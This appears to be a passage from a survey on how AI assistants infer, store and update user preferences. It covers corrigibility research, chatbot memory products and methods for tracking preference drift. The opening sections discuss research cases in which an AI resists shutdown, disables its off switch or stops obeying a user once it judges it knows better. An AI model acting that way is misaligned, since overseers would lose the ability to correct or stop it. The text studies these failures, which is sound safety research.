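The argument also gets weaker as the machine learns. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders. The robot obeyed her less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The paper presents this as a benefit and proves that, with a correct model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and does better if the person is not perfectly rational. But after eight months of notes, an assistant may have very little uncertainty left, so by this argument it has little reason to wait.

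Designers can't fix this by making the machine very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes the machine less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and others showing that even a machine with the right goal can resist shutdown when it knows things the person does not.

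### When the model of the person is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument relies on the machine having a correct model. His example is a small game in which a safe action is worth 1 point and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 points or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the machine calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It then rates the risky action higher for either value of $\theta$, so the person can't change its choice by telling it the value. In 5% of cases, the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, so the person loses 50 points. These cases lower the average score by 2.5 points, more than the other cases can add.

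Adding a shutdown order does not help, because the faulty machine has no reason to follow it. This machine was uncertain about $\theta$ but not about the formula in which $\theta$ appears. An assistant can have the same problem without a programming error. Suppose the accountant wants to resign to look after a sick parent, but the assistant's model of her contains only career goals and moods. It may interpret her insistence as anger and become more confident of this each time she repeats the request.

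Milli and colleagues had studied wrong models a few months earlier, and their results suggest that designers can at least influence which way the robot errs. In their simulations, the robot obeyed too little when its model left out something the person cared about, and obeyed more when its model included irrelevant factors. They therefore recommend richer models. They also consider a robot that ignores its prior and acts on whichever preference best explains the person's orders so far. Such a robot should nearly always follow the first order, so if it would not, its model is probably missing something and it should fall back on obedience. Carey objects that a check of this kind catches only some errors and leaves the robot just as hard to correct when its model has other errors.

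A simpler remedy is to program the machine to shut down when told to, whatever it has inferred. In Carey's game, this gives the person a way to earn 0.9 points on average. Carey would rather rely on one small, verified piece of code than trust the whole model. But his faulty machine still causes losses if it can avoid situations where the person can order a shutdown. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a machine that works properly shuts down. If the reward only offsets what the machine loses by stopping, a tiny benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the machine avoid it.

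*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces reliance on uncertain preferences with separate safety utility functions that rank above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh them. This seems a better response to Carey's objection than adding more uncertainty about $\theta$, though someone still has to specify the safety utilities correctly.

Even a machine without a programming error can be hard to correct if it reads people too literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot helping someone to build one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A her next block has to go at the side. For shape B it can go at the side or on top. If she places it at the side, Bayes' rule turns a prior belief $b$ in shape A into

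$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If the robot's prior for shape A is 20%, its probability for A rises only to 33%, so it goes on to build shape B. When the prior for A is below one third, the person can't place her next block in any way that stops the robot from building B, however rational the robot assumes she is.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted shape B could have made that clear by building upwards, so the robot infers that a block at the side means shape A. Other researchers worry that this can backfire when people aren't trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that it still makes the robot more responsive to what people do. Their proof covers only games in which each goal has its own distinguishing action, and real requests often have no such action.

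### Preferences and irrationality

All these methods assume something about how people turn preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a machine could learn this process from behaviour, along with the preferences themselves. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They then suppose the machine already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

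Even this does not reveal what the person wants. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. A user who always picks the short answer fits all of these descriptions:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Short answers | She picks what she wants |
| Long answers | She reliably picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She picks short answers regardless |
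| To do whatever she in fact does | She picks what she wants |

The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity. Reversing the sign of $\beta$ and of every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of choices could distinguish a user who likes brevity from one who hates it but tends to choose what they dislike. The possible damage is large, because whatever a machine does without knowing the reward function, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

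Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. Describing the perverse user takes only a couple more minus signs than describing the sensible one. The explanations in the last two rows of the table are about as simple as any can be, because they add almost nothing to a list of what the user does. A realistic account has to specify which biases she has and how strong they are. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers sway people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. It is therefore probably more complex than the silly accounts, although the researchers offer this as a conjecture.

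So the machine needs normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible preference or a reasonable choice, which it can't learn from observation alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. A mild assumption, such as that people usually choose better than chance, is enough to rule out the perverse user.

Preferences are harder to infer when two explanations of the same behavior are both sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Seeing her play when she already knows his cards would help show which explanation is right. So would looking at how she reached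 the decision, if one could tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob. Both methods still need assumptions about how her motives lead to her choices.

Alice's burgers raise the same problem. She may like burgers and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to be healthy and have little willpower on Fridays. The assistant should act differently in the two cases, but watching more Fridays won't show which is true. It could ask her, but her answer is more behaviour to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values shift with the order of the questions. Her answer helps only if the assistant assumes that what she says when calm is better evidence of what she wants than what she orders when hungry. Many people would accept that assumption, but the designers or Alice must supply it because the assistant can't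 learn it from her orders.

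## How an assistant stores a model of its user

An assistant can learn a preference only if it keeps a record of what the person said or did. In the earlier example of short and long answers, the record was a single probability. Commercial assistants mostly keep text instead, and how they store it affects which mistakes they make later.

### Forms of user model

The simplest user model is the old conversation itself. A language model reads the text in its context window before it replies, and the assistant's software can put earlier messages there. When the history grows too long, the software can search it and insert only the passages that seem relevant, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

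Other systems write new text about the user. They may keep short notes, such as "User is vegetarian", or a profile of a few paragraphs that they rewrite after further conversations.

A developer can also fit numbers to each person. One way is to give every user $u$ their own reward function,

$$r_u(x, y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

where $\phi(x, y)$ lists features of an answer $y$ to a query $x$, such as brevity and formality, and $w_u$ holds the weights that best explain this user's past choices. Someone with a weight of 2 on brevity and 0.5 on formality would usually accept a chattier answer if it were shorter.

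A language model can guess a person's age or education from how they write, and adjust its reply without writing anything down. These guesses exist only in the numbers that the network computes while reading. Researchers can sometimes detect them by training a small classifier on those numbers, but ordinary users can't.

| Form | What it keeps | What it loses | Can the user read and correct it? |
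|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history in the context window | Exact words, in order | Whatever no longer fits | Yes, though a correction sits beside the old remark |
| Retrieved passages | Exact words of some remarks | Nearby messages, and remarks the search misses | They can read or delete the chats, but don't control the search |
| Short notes | One fact per note | Reasons, doubts and often the date | Usually, note by note |
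| Profile summary | The general picture | Detail, and where each statement came from | Only the part that the product displays |
| Per-user parameters | How strongly the person prefers something | Reasons, dates and exceptions | Rarely, except by giving more feedback |
| Unwritten inferences | Guesses from the current text | Everything, once that text is gone | No, though they can contradict a guess they notice |

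### One remark in a memory system

In March, a user called Nadia asks an assistant what to eat before long runs and adds, "I'm training for a marathon." Earlier in the chat, she said she hadn't entered a race yet and might settle for a half marathon. Details vary by product, but a typical memory system handles her remark in six steps.

The first is extraction, in which a language model reads the chat and writes down whatever looks useful for later, here "User is training for a marathon". The note leaves out Nadia's doubts, and also the date unless the software adds one. The system can also attribute a statement to the wrong person. If Nadia had pasted in a message from her brother containing the same words, the system might still have written the note about her.

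Extraction can also turn a request into a recorded preference. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined real ChatGPT notes and found that ChatGPT had stored one person's request for "bands like Nirvana" as "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but someone choosing music for a friend's party could have typed the same request.

The system then summarises its notes, and might condense several into "Marathon runner, interested in nutrition". This makes training that ends on race day sound like a permanent trait. Zaman and Hoque (2026) report in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* that ChatGPT's memory similarly condenses temporary symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits.

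The system then compares the new note with those it already has. It commonly turns each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely two lists $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Similarity search finds notes on the same subject, but a high score doesn't mean that the notes agree. "Is training for a marathon" and "has given up marathon training" would probably score as very similar, so the assistant needs another way to detect that one cancels the other.

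In the fourth step, the system adds the new note, merges it with an old one or discards it. Suppose an old note says that Nadia likes 20-minute workouts, based on something she wrote when she had a newborn. Merging it with the new note about marathon training could produce "Prefers 20-minute workouts for marathon training", which she never said and which would make a poor training plan. Keeping both notes avoids inventing a preference but leaves the conflict to be resolved later.

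In September, Nadia asks for a week of family dinner ideas. The fifth step, retrieval, picks the marathon note because it concerns food. The note no longer specifies that she was talking about her own meals before long runs. In the last step, the software inserts the note into the text that the model reads before answering. Because the note is a plain statement in the present tense, the model plans high-carbohydrate dinners for four people.

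A stored fact about a user can also become outdated. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about marathon training, later tears a knee ligament and never mentions it. The chatbot then tailors every meal plan and fitness suggestion to a very active person. The system recorded what the person said correctly, and a perfect copy of the original chat would have been just as outdated.

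### Memory in current products

The memory systems of ChatGPT and Claude have changed in nearly opposite directions. ChatGPT's began in 2024 as a list of saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, acknowledges that these tended to go stale and introduces a stronger version of a background process that reads many chats and combines them into a memory. Claude's memory used to be a summary rebuilt every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves separate topics during the chat, so a changed deadline is available in the next conversation. Paying users can also have Claude search old chats.

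Gemini keeps facts that users enter themselves or ask it to remember, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. It can also draw on past chats, a setting that was on by default when Google announced it in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. In early 2026, Google was also offering adult subscribers in the United States Personal Intelligence, which can use their email, photos, searches and YouTube history. Microsoft's Copilot saves details and preferences from conversations. Microsoft may also use these memories to choose advertisements for adults without a Microsoft 365 subscription, who can turn this off.

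The products differ in how much of the user model users can inspect. Anthropic shows everything Claude has saved, sorted by topic, and users can edit or delete each entry. ChatGPT shows a summary that users can correct, and it sometimes lists the sources behind a personalised reply. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary can leave out things ChatGPT remembers, and that the listed sources may not include everything that shaped the reply. A user who corrects every line of the summary may therefore still get replies based on information it doesn't show.

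Deleting a fact completely usually takes more than one step, because a product may hold it in several places:

| Assistant | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file that contains it, correct the summary, and disconnect apps that hold it |
| Gemini with connected apps | Delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app that holds it |
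| Claude | Delete the memory entry as well as the chat, since deleting the chat leaves the entry in place |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (the work version) | Delete the saved memory and turn off personalisation from chat history |

According to Microsoft, Copilot's inferences from past chats are separate from its saved memories, which explains the last row. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the subject come up less often but doesn't delete anything. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

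Turning memory off is different from erasing it. Copilot keeps its saved memories when a user turns the feature off, and ChatGPT can build new ones from old chats if the user turns memory back on. Claude has separate buttons to pause memory and to permanently reset it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also have temporary or incognito chats that don't add to memory. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use existing memories unless the user chooses the unpersonalised version before starting.

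Some services let users move their memories from one assistant to another. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that users paste into their old assistant to get a list of everything it has stored, word for word where possible. They paste the answer into Claude, which extracts the important parts and saves them as new entries. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar process for Gemini, which also lets users upload their full chat history, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

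A transferred note goes through extraction a second time. Anthropic's prompt asks for the date of each memory only "if available", so Nadia's marathon could reach the new service in December without a date and be mistaken for new information. Anthropic also calls these imports experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Uploading the full chats keeps more evidence, but Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models. OpenAI's and Microsoft's instructions for managing memory include no comparable way to import memories from a competitor.

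### What ChatGPT saved about its users

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The users obtained copies of their data under European data protection law (GDPR) and donated them. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without a detected request from the user. To find requests, the researchers searched the preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", which would miss a request such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". But the search would have to miss a great many requests to change the overall result. Zaman and Hoque, who studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also searched in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for spelling mistakes, and they still classed over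 95% of entries as automatic.

About 52% of the entries in Dash and colleagues' sample contained psychological information (a person's feelings, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge or beliefs). Desires, which included preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of those entries and emotions in 14%. Among these entries, ChatGPT therefore saved information an assistant needs to act on someone's preferences more often than it saved passing moods.

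Personal data as the GDPR defines it appeared in 28% of entries, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. These two percentages are rough because GPT-4o classified the entries, and its labels matched those of the human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100. For the psychological categories, the agreement was 93%. OpenAI's policy was to avoid saving sensitive information unless the user asked. Claude's current default is stricter and leaves out topics such as health, religion and politics until the user opts in.

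Dash and colleagues conclude that most memory entries represent the conversations faithfully, and they describe 84% as directly grounded in what users said. That figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared somewhere in the user's history. The history included earlier memory entries, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one. When entries were compared only with the message that triggered them, the overlap was 47%.

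GPT-4o's judgement of whether each entry followed from the history is more informative. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries were rated too low because their information came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o did not see. Even correct ratings would show only that an entry was accurate when ChatGPT wrote it. Neither study checked how many entries were still true months later. Both also counted notes written during conversations, so their results may not hold for the newer background summaries.

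### What repeated rewriting does to notes

A profile that the system keeps rewriting can get worse even when all the information going into it is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with notes about tasks instead of people. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI family that it could already solve without notes. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 53%.

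In the paper's abstract, 54% is the share of puzzles the model failed, but in the results it is roughly the share the model still solved. The correct failure rate is about 46%.

When the model wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds. This suggests that the piecemeal updates had lowered its accuracy. Nineteen puzzles is a small sample, so the researchers also ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once without notes. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved probably raises the no-notes score a little, but it can't explain the fall between the first and tenth rounds.

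Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do when it updated its notes:

| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites old notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, and can see the old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, and can't see the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original records instead of notes | 76.6% |

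Rewriting notes did more damage than any other step, while deleting them helped. The model also did better when it couldn't see its earlier notes while writing new ones, because mistakes in the old notes could no longer influence the new ones. Even the best note-taking method did worse than keeping the original records, so some information is lost the first time the model summarises anything.

The notes contained three kinds of error. The model grouped experiences that did not belong together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew overly narrow lessons from runs of similar examples. An assistant could make the same errors in its model of a user. It could combine remarks from two people who share an account, shorten "vegetarian food when my sister visits" to "vegetarian", or conclude from a month of wedding planning that someone cares mainly about flowers.

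More capable models have the same problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. When it managed its own notes, its score peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58% with notes, then fell to 48%, still above where it started.

It's unclear how far these results carry over to notes about people. The correct solution to a puzzle never changes, so old records of it stay accurate. An assistant that kept every message from Nadia would have her exact words and probably their dates, but it would also have all her abandoned plans and need to work out which ones still applied. Zhang and colleagues accept that an assistant can't rely on raw records alone, since they grow without limit. They recommend keeping the originals as evidence and summarising them only selectively. This seems sensible for people too, at least where the user agrees to the storage, because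 a doubtful note can then be traced to the remark behind it.

### Errors and remedies

In the best-documented case in the press, Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. According to Hindustan Times, it then brought up the divorce when he asked about his schedule and when he complained about work. It also mentioned his diet when he wanted restaurants on holiday. The chatbot's notes were accurate, but it used them in conversations very different from the ones they came from.

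Notes can also describe the wrong person. A parent who asks about a child's attention problems might later get productivity advice for someone with ADHD, and people who share an account might get each other's career advice. Google gives the example of a user whose photos suggest that he loves golf, when he only goes to the course for his son. All three examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how common the error is.

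An assistant can limit stale notes by giving them expiry dates. OpenAI's new system does something similar, changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip should have ended. This stops the assistant from recommending restaurants in the wrong country. But the user may have cancelled the trip, so a safer note would read "planned to visit Singapore in July 2026". Expiry dates also suit plans better than tastes, because a liking for spicy food has no obvious end date. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for long-term accuracy, which rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

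Scoping limits where a note applies. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and Del Rosario did something similar by using different chatbots for different parts of his life. The drawback is that useful facts aren't shared either. He likes it when a chatbot planning a road trip knows that his children need car seats, but he would have to tell each chatbot separately.

The third remedy is to confirm a note with the user, either when saving it or before relying on it. According to Microsoft, the work version of Copilot displays "Memory updated" when it saves something. Claude shows a notice when it saves a sensitive topic. A notice lets people object, but they may ignore it, and it won't reflect later changes.

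Whether the assistant should ask again before using a note depends on the stakes as well as on how sure it is. Suppose it is 95% sure that Nadia is still training. A plan that suits her is worth 10 points, and a hard training plan loses 50 if her knee is injured. Using the note without asking is worth 7 points on average. Asking first loses 1 point for the annoyance but avoids the harmful plan, so it is worth 8.5 on average. In the earlier example about report length, the assistant was also 95% sure but did better by not asking, because a report of the wrong length was useless but not harmful.

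## Methods for following a preference as it changes

A learner that treats a preference as fixed gives a choice from last year the same weight as one from this morning, so after a long history its estimate is slow to adjust when the preference changes.

### How quickly a learner changes its mind

The user in the earlier example picks a short answer with probability 0.8 if she prefers brevity and 0.3 if she prefers detail. Each short pick therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers brevity by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and each long pick divides them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. Starting from even odds, 30 short picks bring them to about 6 trillion to 1. If she then comes to prefer detail, the number $n$ of long picks that reverses this belief has to satisfy

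$$3.5^{n} > \left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{30}, \quad \text{so} \quad n > \frac{30\,\ln(0.8/0.3)}{\ln 3.5} \approx 23.5$$

That means the user would have to pick the long answer 24 times in a row. In practice it would probably take about 50 choices, because a user who prefers detail still picks the short answer 30% of the time, and each of those picks sets the learner back.

A small change to the calculation makes it much faster. Before each choice, a second learner allows a 5% chance that her preference has switched since the last one. If $p$ is its current probability that she prefers brevity, it first computes

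$$p' = 0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)$$

and then applies Bayes' rule to $p'$. During the 30 short picks, its confidence levels off at about 97%, because the allowance keeps pulling it back. Before the first long pick, the allowance lowers it to 92.3%, and the pick itself lowers it to 0.2 × 0.923/(0.2 × 0.923 + 0.7 × 0.077), or 77%. The next allowance brings it to 75% and the second long pick to 46%. So this learner reverses its belief after two long picks instead of 24.

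The cost is that it overreacts to noise. A user who still prefers brevity picks a long answer 20% of the time, so she picks two in a row about once every 30 choices. Each time, the learner wrongly switches to detail, although one more short pick brings it back. A smaller allowance reduces these false alarms but slows the learner down:

| Chance of a switch before each choice | Highest confidence it reaches | Long picks in a row that reverse it after 30 short ones | How often a user who still prefers brevity makes such a run |
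|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% | 24 | Practically never |
| 1% | 99.4% | 4 | About once in 780 choices |
| 5% | 96.9% | 2 | About once in 30 choices |

How much change a method should allow for depends on how often people's preferences change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examines 1,554 lasting interests in records of what real users engaged with. Users kept returning to 77% of these interests, while 13% faded. This suggests that a method that is slow to revise its estimates suits most interests, though what people engage with also depends on what a platform shows them. Sudden bursts of interest are harder to classify because they may reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting interest.

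### Giving old data less weight

Developers can also build forgetting into training. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that adjusts a chat model directly from pairs of answers, without first fitting a separate reward function. Ordinary DPO counts every comparison equally, so once preferences have changed, the old comparisons act like wrong labels. The researchers' version, non-stationary DPO, minimises

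$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma(h_i)$$

where $t_i$ is the time of comparison $i$ and $T$ is the present. The number $h_i$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the answer that the person preferred and away from the other one, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the value in several of the experiments, a comparison from the latest time step has full weight, one from 14 steps earlier has about half, and one from 50 steps earlier has 8%. A hundred steps of data then weigh about as much as 20 undiscounted ones.

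Son and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama 2, using simulated changes in preferences. In one dataset, answers to opinion questions moved gradually over 100 time steps from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard methods. Writing the time step into the prompt made no meaningful difference. In other datasets, the researchers labelled early comparisons by one standard and later ones by another. The gap between the methods reached 20 points when the change was large and recent, and discounting did not make predictions worse when preferences stayed the same.

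An alternative is a sliding window, which keeps only recent data. In a synthetic test, it was about as accurate as discounting but took more training steps.

Son and colleagues also prove, for a simplified class of models, that the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most proportional to $B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $B_T$ is an upper limit on the total drift. If the drift stays the same, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, while halving the standard bounds for stable preferences takes only 4 times as much. The proof sets $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so the model should forget faster when preferences drift faster. A developer would have to know the drift in advance to use this formula, but in the synthetic test, any value of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy.

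This method trains one model on many comparisons before release. It could follow a shift in public opinion but would not detect Daniel's switch from coffee to tea unless someone applied the same weighting to his own choices.

### Detecting a change

A learner can also use its full history until it sees signs of a change. This suits preferences that stay the same for long periods and then switch suddenly. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) calls this kind of environment "piecewise-stationary".

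*Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) describes a system that detects changes in preference by comparing short-term and long-term averages. The system scores five features of each turn, such as length, tone and formality. For each feature, the short-term average is the plain average of the last few turns, and the long-term average is an exponential moving average, which gives older turns less weight. The system treats a large gap between the two, relative to their usual variation, as a sign of change.

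Suppose a user has long received replies of length 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The short-term average covers three turns, and the long-term average keeps 90% of its old value at each update. After one reply of length 0.2, the averages differ by 0.14. After three in a row, they differ by 0.44, because the short-term average has fallen to 0.2 and the long-term average only to 0.64. If the alarm triggers when the difference exceeds 0.3, the system ignores a single short reply but reacts to the third in a row.

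This design measures length and information density on the assistant's own replies. If the assistant became wordier for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences, the system could record a preference for long replies that the user never had. Sun and colleagues evaluated the system with questions about past conversations, which don't show whether it detects changes in preferences correctly.

An assistant can react almost immediately to a changed preference when the user's next message reveals it. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) tests a tutoring assistant by switching a student's preference between direct and interactive teaching partway through a lesson. The assistant could adapt one turn after the student's reply first reflected the switch. It fitted the student's preference better than a purely direct tutor in 61% of comparisons and better than a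 purely interactive one in 68%. It won 43% of comparisons against a tutor that knew about the switch in advance.

A system often gets feedback only on the answer it gave. If it always gives short answers, it may never get evidence that the user would now prefer long ones. It therefore has to explore by sometimes giving an answer that it doesn't expect to be the best. *PREFER* (2026) tests this with a system that personalises summaries of reviews. When a simulated user's interest moved from one aspect of the reviews to another, a version that chose its material partly at random recovered better than one that did not.

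Exploration is wasted on users whose preferences are stable. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proves that no fixed rate of exploration is best both when preferences are stable and when they change. Its method instead explores more with users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly. It also becomes more uncertain only about the kind of answer whose rating it predicted badly. If a user cares about length and formality, and only her preference about length reverses, discounting or a sliding window increases the system's uncertainty about both, so it has to learn her preference about formality again.

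The researchers tested PEARL on 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models, and simulated drift by reversing some users' preferences. With moderate drift, it scored 4.0 points higher than a method that always gives the answer predicted to be best. It also beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. A model that never updated did worse than choosing at random. These results support selective forgetting, but a complete reversal of someone's preferences is much more drastic than the partial changes PEARL is meant for. PEARL's measure of recent errors gives the latest one a weight of 70%, so it can react to a single surprising rating, which might be noise.

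### Rewriting stored notes

A written note has no weight that the system can gradually reduce. Adding a new preference while leaving the old note unchanged is risky, because the model can still answer from the older fact even when the system retrieves the latest one (*When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, 2026). This is a reason to overwrite old notes or mark them as outdated.

In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested how well models keep their own notes up to date, using 78 questions about facts that changed during conversations, such as where a friend had moved. When given the relevant conversations, GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly. When it could use only its notes, which it rewrote after each session, accuracy fell to 77%. In many of the failures, the notes were missing the fact or still contained the old version.

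The notes had a harsh limit of 300 characters, or about 50 words, but more space did not obviously help. In a smaller test with 25 questions and a weaker model, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 sessions to 48, and it stayed at 28% when the notes could be 24 times as long. Training a small open model to keep its notes current raised its score from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78. The gain is small and comes from a single training run, though Patel trained the model only on artificial conversations and tested it on more realistic ones.

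One new fact can also make several notes outdated. If a user moves from Leeds to Madrid, the notes about their commute and gym are probably outdated too. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype called CUPMem that finds and revises affected notes when it saves new information, so that the model doesn't have to resolve the conflict while answering.

In the puzzle experiments described earlier, a model that rewrote its notes did much worse than one that only added and deleted notes. For preferences, it seems safer to leave the old note's wording alone and add an end date, as in "preferred coffee until October 2026". If Daniel's switch to tea turns out to be temporary, the assistant can restore the old note.

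### Asking, acting and accepting corrections

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combine stored notes with two kinds of feedback. They did most of the work at Meta, and they call the method PAHF after the paper's title. The agent handles each request in three steps:

1. Before acting, it searches its notes about the user. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question and saves the answer.
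2. It acts on the request, using the notes it found and any answer it received.
3. If the user corrects the result, a language model checks whether the correction contains anything worth remembering. The agent then merges it into the most similar existing note, or adds a new note if none is similar enough.

In one example from the research, a robot asks Kate for her favourite drink and saves the answer, Coke. The next day she is sleepy and asks for a drink. The robot brings Coke, and she tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day she is sleepy again, so it brings tea, but she now prefers coffee. The robot made the first mistake because its note was incomplete, and the second because Kate's preference had changed. It had no reason to ask on the third day, because its notes already covered what she prefers when she is sleepy.

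Liang and colleagues prove that over $T$ requests, the expected number of mistakes is at most of the order

$$O\left(K + \gamma\,T\,m^{-k}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of times the user's preferences change. Each change causes about one mistake, because the agent acts on the outdated note once, receives a correction and updates the note. The rest of the formula covers the $\gamma T$ ambiguous requests, where $\gamma$ is the share of requests that are ambiguous (above, it was a discount factor). The agent may ask $k$ questions about each one, and every question has $m$ possible answers that divide the remaining possibilities evenly. One question reduces the chance of a mistake to at most $1/m$, and $k$ questions reduce it to at most $m^{-k}$.

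For example, an agent might handle 1,000 requests, 20% of them ambiguous, while the user's preference changes five times. If it asks two questions per ambiguous request, each with four possible answers, the formula gives 5 + 200/16, or 17.5 mistakes, up to a constant factor. With four questions, it gives 5.8. But the bound includes no penalty for asking questions. The researchers suggest choosing $k$ close to $\log_m T$, which brings the second term down to 1 or less. Here, that would mean five questions for each ambiguous request, or 1,000 in total.

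The bound also assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after every change. If she corrected only one mistake in four, the agent would make four mistakes on average after each change, and it could make many more after changes that users never announce.

Questions alone don't solve this problem, because the agent asks only when it is unsure. Once it has a clear note, it stops asking, and without corrections it has no way to know that the note has become outdated. Liang and colleagues prove that such an agent's mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of requests, however long it works with the user.

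Their proof covers agents that ask only about ambiguous requests. An agent could instead become less sure of its notes over time. The learner that assumes a 1% chance of a switch each round starts out 99.4% sure and, without new evidence, falls below 90% after 11 rounds. In the earlier example about report length, where a correct guess earned 10 points and asking lost 1, asking becomes worthwhile again at that point. The agent would catch some changes without first making a mistake, but it would also ask about many preferences that hadn't changed.

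The researchers tested four kinds of agent on simulated users, with GPT-4o as the agent's language model. One set of tasks involved fetching and placing objects at home or in an office, for 40 users. In the other, the agent chose between three products for 20 users, or bought nothing if none was suitable. The agents first learned the users' preferences with feedback, then handled new requests without it. The researchers then changed the users' preferences and repeated both phases. The table gives the success rates in the two phases without feedback:

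| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
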